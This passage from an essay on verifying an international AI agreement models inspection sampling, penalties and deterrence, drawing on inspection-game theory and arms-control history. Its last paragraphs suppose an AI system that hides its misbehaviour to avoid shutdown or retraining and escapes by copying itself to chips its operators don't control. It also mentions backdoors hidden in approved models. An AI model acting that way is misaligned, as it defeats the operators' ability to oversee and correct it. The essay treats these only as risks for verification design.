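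Such a body may take years to reach a finding. In 1983, the United States discovered a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow an early-warning radar. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space. The two countries had a standing commission for such questions, but the Soviet government didn't admit the violation until 1989. Satellites could watch the radar throughout, whereas the evidence in an AI case is in A's building. A should therefore have to preserve every record connected with an open case, and the agreement should count a missing record as a failed challenge.

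## How sampling rates and penalties deter cheating

B's 11,000 daily checks can't stop forbidden requests and will miss nearly all of them. They protect B only if A decides beforehand that cheating isn't worth the risk. That decision depends on A's chance of getting caught, the penalty and what A stands to gain.

### What the original theorem guarantees

The term "covert adversary" comes from Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), a paper on cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute a joint result from private inputs. Designers of such protocols had mostly assumed either an opponent who follows the rules but tries to learn secrets from the messages they see, or one who will do anything to cheat. Protocols against the first were fast but gave little protection, while few protocols against the second were fast enough to use. Aumann and Lindell added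 an opponent in between, who will cheat but doesn't want to get caught, which they thought described many businesses and governments.

Their definition includes a deterrence factor ε between 0 and 1. If a party tries to cheat, the honest parties detect it with probability at least ε. The cheater may still succeed and learn the others' secrets, but the protocol never accuses an innocent party. In their example, one party prepares an encrypted program for the other to run. To deter tampering, the first party prepares two copies, and the other opens one at random to check it, which gives ε = 1/2. Opening nine of ten copies gives ε = 9/10.

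The guarantee covers only the runs in which a party cheats. A party that cheats in one run out of 100 can't be caught in half of all runs.

Cankaya adds the penalty and states that cheating isn't worthwhile if the detection probability times the penalty exceeds the expected gain. In the theorem, the detection probability ε follows from mathematics and applies to every attempt, however small. But in a verification system that checks 11,000 of 17 billion requests, a single forbidden request has a 0.000065% chance of being sampled, so B is likely to catch A only if A breaks the rules many times. B also needs taps that record everything and software that recognizes a violation. Unlike the protocol, the inspectors sometimes accuse a party that followed the rules.

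### Four years of gains

In the earlier example of 1,000 forbidden requests a day, B's daily chance of catching one is about 0.065%. To deter A, the penalty must therefore be more than about 1,500 times A's daily gain (1/0.00065).

That sounds hopeless, but 1,500 days' gain is only about four years' worth. If A cheats for a whole year, B's chance rises to 21%, and the penalty has to be about five times the year's gain. This is hardly any easier, since five years' gain is more than 1,700 days' worth. Time raises the risk and the gain together. (The second figure is slightly higher because it credits A with a full year's gain even if B catches it in March.)

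Cheating on a larger scale doesn't change much either, because 2,000 requests a day double both the gain and the risk. As long as the gain grows in proportion to the number of violations, the condition for a single violation is enough:

sampling rate × sensitivity × penalty > gain from one violation

The figures here are based on the assumption that checks never miss a violation (100% sensitivity). B can therefore deter A equally well by raising either the sampling rate or the penalty tenfold.

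No court can make a state comply by fining it, so the main penalty is probably the loss of the agreement. If each day of the agreement is worth ten times as much to A as a day of cheating, losing it for five months is enough to deter cheating. B has little to threaten A with if A never valued the agreement much.

### Smaller, later and less certain penalties

Real penalties are likely to be weaker than this. The parties may cap them, a finding may take years, and A may doubt that B will act on it. The table shows how many checks B needs to deter the same 1,000 requests a day when penalties are weaker. The numbers are based on the assumptions that A's government cares 20% less about a penalty for each year it is delayed, and that a late penalty arrives after six years, as long as the Soviet government took to admit the violation at Krasnoyarsk.

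| Penalty | Required sampling rate | Checks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 days' gain, prompt and certain | 0.000065% | 11,000 |
| Same, but six years late | 0.00025% | 42,000 |
| Same, but with only a 25% chance that B imposes it | 0.00026% | 44,000 |
| Same, both late and doubtful | 0.001% | 168,000 |
| Capped at 100 days' gain, prompt and certain | 0.001% | 170,000 |
| Capped at 100 days' gain, late and doubtful | 0.015% | 2.6 million |

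Even the 2.6 million replays a day in the last row would need only about 300 GPUs per cluster at a tenfold slowdown, or less than 0.5% of the fleet for three clusters. B can make up for weak penalties by checking more, provided replay can detect the violation reliably. If detection depends on an inspector's judgment, B would also have to deal with the false alarms from 2.6 million checks a day.

A small penalty that is always imposed can also deter more than a large one that rarely is. If B always imposes a penalty worth 100 days' gain, it deters more than one worth 1,500 days' gain that B imposes only one time in 20, because the larger penalty is worth only 75 days on average. The parties might therefore agree on modest automatic penalties, such as switching off a pod for some months, and reserve withdrawal from the treaty for the worst cases.

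### When one success is worth more than the penalty

A finished model doesn't bring in its gains a little at a time. A may get nothing from a secret training project until the last day, and then get something worth more than any penalty. Suppose success is worth G to A, and that if B catches A first, A gets nothing and pays a penalty L. If P is the detection probability, cheating pays when (1 − P) × G is greater than P × L. To deter A, B needs:

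P > G / (G + L)

In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) derives the same threshold for arms control in general. B needs a detection probability above 50% if the prize equals the penalty, and 99% if the prize is 99 times the penalty.

Fortunately, a project of this kind leaves many records. In the earlier example, A runs 64,000 forbidden attempts a day for reinforcement learning. The number of checks B needs depends on the prize and on how long the project takes:

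| Prize compared with penalty | Detection probability needed | Checks a day, 30-day project | Checks a day, 7-day project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 6,100 | 26,000 |
| 9 times | 90% | 20,000 | 87,000 |
| 99 times | 99% | 41,000 | 175,000 |
| 999 times | 99.9% | 61,000 | 262,000 |

In the 30-day project, B needs only about 20,000 more checks a day for each tenfold increase in the prize, because each extra check cuts A's chance of going undetected by the same proportion.

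Sampling more can't raise B's real detection probability, P, above a certain limit. If there is a 5% chance that A has found a way to keep the work out of the record, P can't exceed 95%, and B can't deter a project whose prize is more than 19 times the penalty. Sampling is also poorly suited to catching backdoors. A state that hides one in an approved model commits a single violation, and ordinary requests don't trigger it, so checking more requests reveals almost nothing. Cankaya leaves open whether probabilistic deterrence can work against backdoors.

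If A believes that no one could punish it once the model is finished, L deters it only until then. In *Proving the Negative*, an article on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, Daley (2026) argues that a state expecting a lasting and decisive lead would have no incentive to join a monitoring agreement.

### Why both sides randomize

So far B's sampling rate has been fixed, but B can change it. Audits cost money and produce false alarms, so B will be tempted to audit less if A seems to be complying. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned some of the first work on it.

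Avenhaus explains it with ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. If every passenger paid, inspections would be a waste of money. If the company stopped inspecting, passengers would stop paying, and inspections would be worthwhile again. No fixed choice is stable, so both sides end up randomizing. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs the company €1:

- The company checks 3/60, or 5%, of passengers. A fare dodger then expects to pay €3 in fines per trip, the same as the ticket.
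- One passenger in 60, or 1.7%, travels without a ticket. Each check then brings in €1 in fines on average, exactly its cost.

Inspectors check at a rate that makes passengers indifferent between paying and dodging, and passengers dodge at a rate that makes inspectors indifferent between checking and not checking. Oddly, the share of fare dodgers therefore depends on the fine and the cost of a check but not on the ticket price. A higher ticket price leads to more inspections instead.

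According to Avenhaus, Munich's figures roughly satisfied the formula for the inspection rate. But in 1997 the city's treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. One reason Avenhaus gives is that habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors in time, so the checks weren't really random. B would have the same problem if A could guess which records B would open.

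False alarms make full compliance harder to sustain. If B were certain that A was complying, its audits could only produce false alarms, so it would stop auditing, and A could then cheat. In Avenhaus's model of a treaty, the inspected state therefore cheats some of the time. How often it cheats depends on the audit's error rates and on how the inspector weighs a false alarm against a caught violation. If catching a violation benefits B 100 times as much as a false alarm harms it, and an audit is ten times as likely to flag a violation as to flag honest work, A would cheat in about one period out of 1,000.

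### Announcing the inspection rate

B can do better by announcing its strategy and committing to it, which *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) calls leadership. If B commits to an audit rate slightly above the one that makes A indifferent between cheating and complying, complying is A's best choice. B then has to keep running audits that it expects to find nothing, and A has to believe that it will.

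B announces the rate but not which records it will open. The joint random draw described earlier works well for this because A can see every day that B is still drawing its 11,000 records. Fixing the rate in a treaty also protects the audits if a later government in B wants to save money.

The same idea applies when B has a limited number of inspections to spread over time. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyzes a game in which A can count the inspections and B can't tell whether A cheated in a period without one. If B commits to a random schedule, A complies for as long as B has inspections left. B does better than it would without the commitment, and A does no worse. Once B has used up its inspections, A cheats in every remaining period it can.

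A yearly quota of inspections therefore has a weakness, because B may use it up before the year ends. If B spreads three inspections at random over 12 months, an average of 2.25 months remain after the last one. With seven inspections, the average is about 0.6 months. As an extension of the model, von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency of inspections and use a public randomizing device. Daily sampling of AI workloads can work this way because the checks never run out.

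### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union stalled in early 1963 over a quota on how many ambiguous tremors inspectors could investigate each year.

The United States originally asked for 12 to 20 inspections a year. In December 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted what he took to be an American offer of two to four. He based this on conversations between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of the official history of American foreign policy, notes that Dean and the Soviet minister had talked without an interpreter.

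By April, the West was asking for seven inspections and Khrushchev was offering three. In a joint letter (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State*, 1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister Harold Macmillan wrote that this gap "should not be impossible to resolve". They raised the idea of a quota covering several years, which each side could use more flexibly. They also wanted to agree on how inspections would work before deciding the number, whereas Khrushchev wanted to decide the number first.

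Khrushchev had told Kennedy in January that he considered inspections unnecessary and was offering two or three only to get an agreement. He regarded any more than three as spying. When the final talks opened in July, he withdrew the offer, and the three governments signed a treaty that allowed underground tests to continue.

Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not findings by seismologists. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 100 doubtful tremors a year, five of which were secret tests, and inspectors visited a random selection. Three inspections would have a 14% chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 31% chance. By the threshold above, the penalty would have to be about six times the gain from testing with three inspections, and just over twice the gain with seven. Whether either number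 was enough therefore depended partly on how much the Soviet government would mind getting caught, which Kennedy couldn't learn from seismology.

Negotiators of an AI agreement have one advantage over Kennedy and Khrushchev, which is that a few thousand more replays a day give B no more opportunity to spy if the auditing environment doesn't leak information. The sampling rate therefore shouldn't be very controversial. I expect the harder argument to be over what happens after a failed check, such as how many related records B may open and how often its inspectors may examine A's hardware.

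### Catching a violation before it pays off

Nuclear safeguards aim to detect the theft of nuclear material in time to respond. A state that diverts a little plutonium each month gains the most at the end, when it has enough for a bomb. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001) therefore includes a "critical time" in its model, the longest a violation can go undetected before the agreement fails in its purpose.

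Avenhaus analyzes a facility that gets a thorough inspection at the end of every year. A violation becomes more valuable the longer it goes undetected, so without any other inspection, the penalty has to exceed a full year's gain. A surprise is not even necessary to improve on this. One reliable inspection halfway through the year, on a date everyone knows, cuts the longest undetected violation to six months and halves the required penalty. If the halfway inspection misses half of all violations, it works better after four months, and the penalty then has to exceed two-thirds of a year's gain. (These figures leave out the cost of false alarms.)

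For AI, the delay consists of the time until B samples a record, the time until the auditing environment reports, and the time needed to turn a failed check into a finding. In the 30-day reinforcement-learning project, B's 11,000 daily checks give it these chances of stopping A before the end:

| Days from computation to confirmed finding | Days of work that B can check in time | Chance of stopping the project |
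|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 70% |
| 7 | 23 | 61% |
| 21 | 9 | 31% |
| 30 or more | 0 | 0% |

B should therefore sample most records within days of the computation. This conflicts with the advice to have the auditing environment report only weekly, which limits how much B can leak through deliberate faults. A week's delay lowers B's chance of catching a 30-day project in time by about nine percentage points, which seems acceptable, but it would make the audits useless against a project that takes a week. B must also be able to act without waiting years for a joint body. The agreement could let B demand that A suspend the suspicious work while the investigation continues.

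Records should last much longer than the critical time, so that B can check them again with better software. In the earlier example, a new inspector recognizes 80% of fraudulent conversations instead of 20%. If A discounts future penalties by 20% a year, a check with the new inspector within about six years deters A more than a check with the old one today. A discovery after six years may do nothing against a finished model that A is already using.

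B therefore has reason to use most of its checks on fresh records and save some for old ones. A should be required to keep the plaintext for at least as long as the longest project B worries about, plus the time an investigation takes. For fraud and influence campaigns, several years would be better.

### Is one caught instance enough?

Cankaya's argument that B only has to catch one violation holds only if that violation leads to a penalty.

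Evidence of cheating may not convince anyone except B. Cryptographers found the same problem in the original covert model. *Calling Out Cheaters* (Asharov and Orlandi, 2012) notes that an honest party who detects cheating can't prove it to a judge. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) cites this as one reason covert protocols are unusable in many practical settings. Asharov and Orlandi propose a certificate that the victim can publish without revealing anything about their own data, and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. They expect the fear of public humiliation or legal trouble to deter cheating far more than private detection does, so even a low probability of detection would be enough.

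Some violations of an AI agreement would come with such a certificate. If the taps have signed a hash and A can't produce matching data, any third party can confirm the failure. A forbidden conversation is much harder to prove to outsiders, because the text has to stay in the auditing environment and A can keep its own cluster from confirming the verdict.

Suppose other governments believe B only after it catches three separate violations. This requirement isn't a serious problem if B samples enough to expect several catches. A 95% chance of catching at least three violations takes only about twice the sampling rate needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one. But at a low sampling rate, the requirement ruins the deterrent. In the example with 1,000 forbidden requests a day, B's chance of catching enough violations within a year falls from 21% to about 0.2%. B would have to use its first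 catch to open related records instead of waiting for random sampling to find more violations.

Even good evidence may not lead to a penalty, because punishing A usually hurts B too. In August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it was ending a three-year moratorium on nuclear tests, so the United States didn't need to prove anything. Kennedy ordered underground tests within a week. But he worried about the reaction to atmospheric tests, his advisers disagreed, and the American atmospheric series began only the following April, almost eight months after the Soviet announcement. A small violation by an otherwise cooperative A would be even easier to overlook. In Daley's example of an AI agreement, the parties define a significant breach and its consequences in advance. This makes the penalty more believable, though a government can still ignore the agreement.

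The condition can also fail when the cheater is an AI system acting on its own rather than a government. If its goals don't depend on what happens to A, sanctions against A are no penalty to it, and no sampling rate will deter it. B's audits can then only detect violations, and at 11,000 checks a day, about 1.5 million forbidden requests would go through on average before one was sampled.

Some AI systems might still behave like covert adversaries. A system that expects its operators to shut it down or retrain it if they notice it misbehaving has a reason to hide, and frequent checks may restrain it while it is hiding. It loses that reason once it no longer needs the operators, for instance after copying itself to chips they don't control. B can also hold A responsible for what its AI systems do, which gives A a reason to supervise them closely, but this helps only as far as A can control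 them. The gateway's limits on what can leave the servers matter more in this case, because they work even on a system that penalties don't deter.
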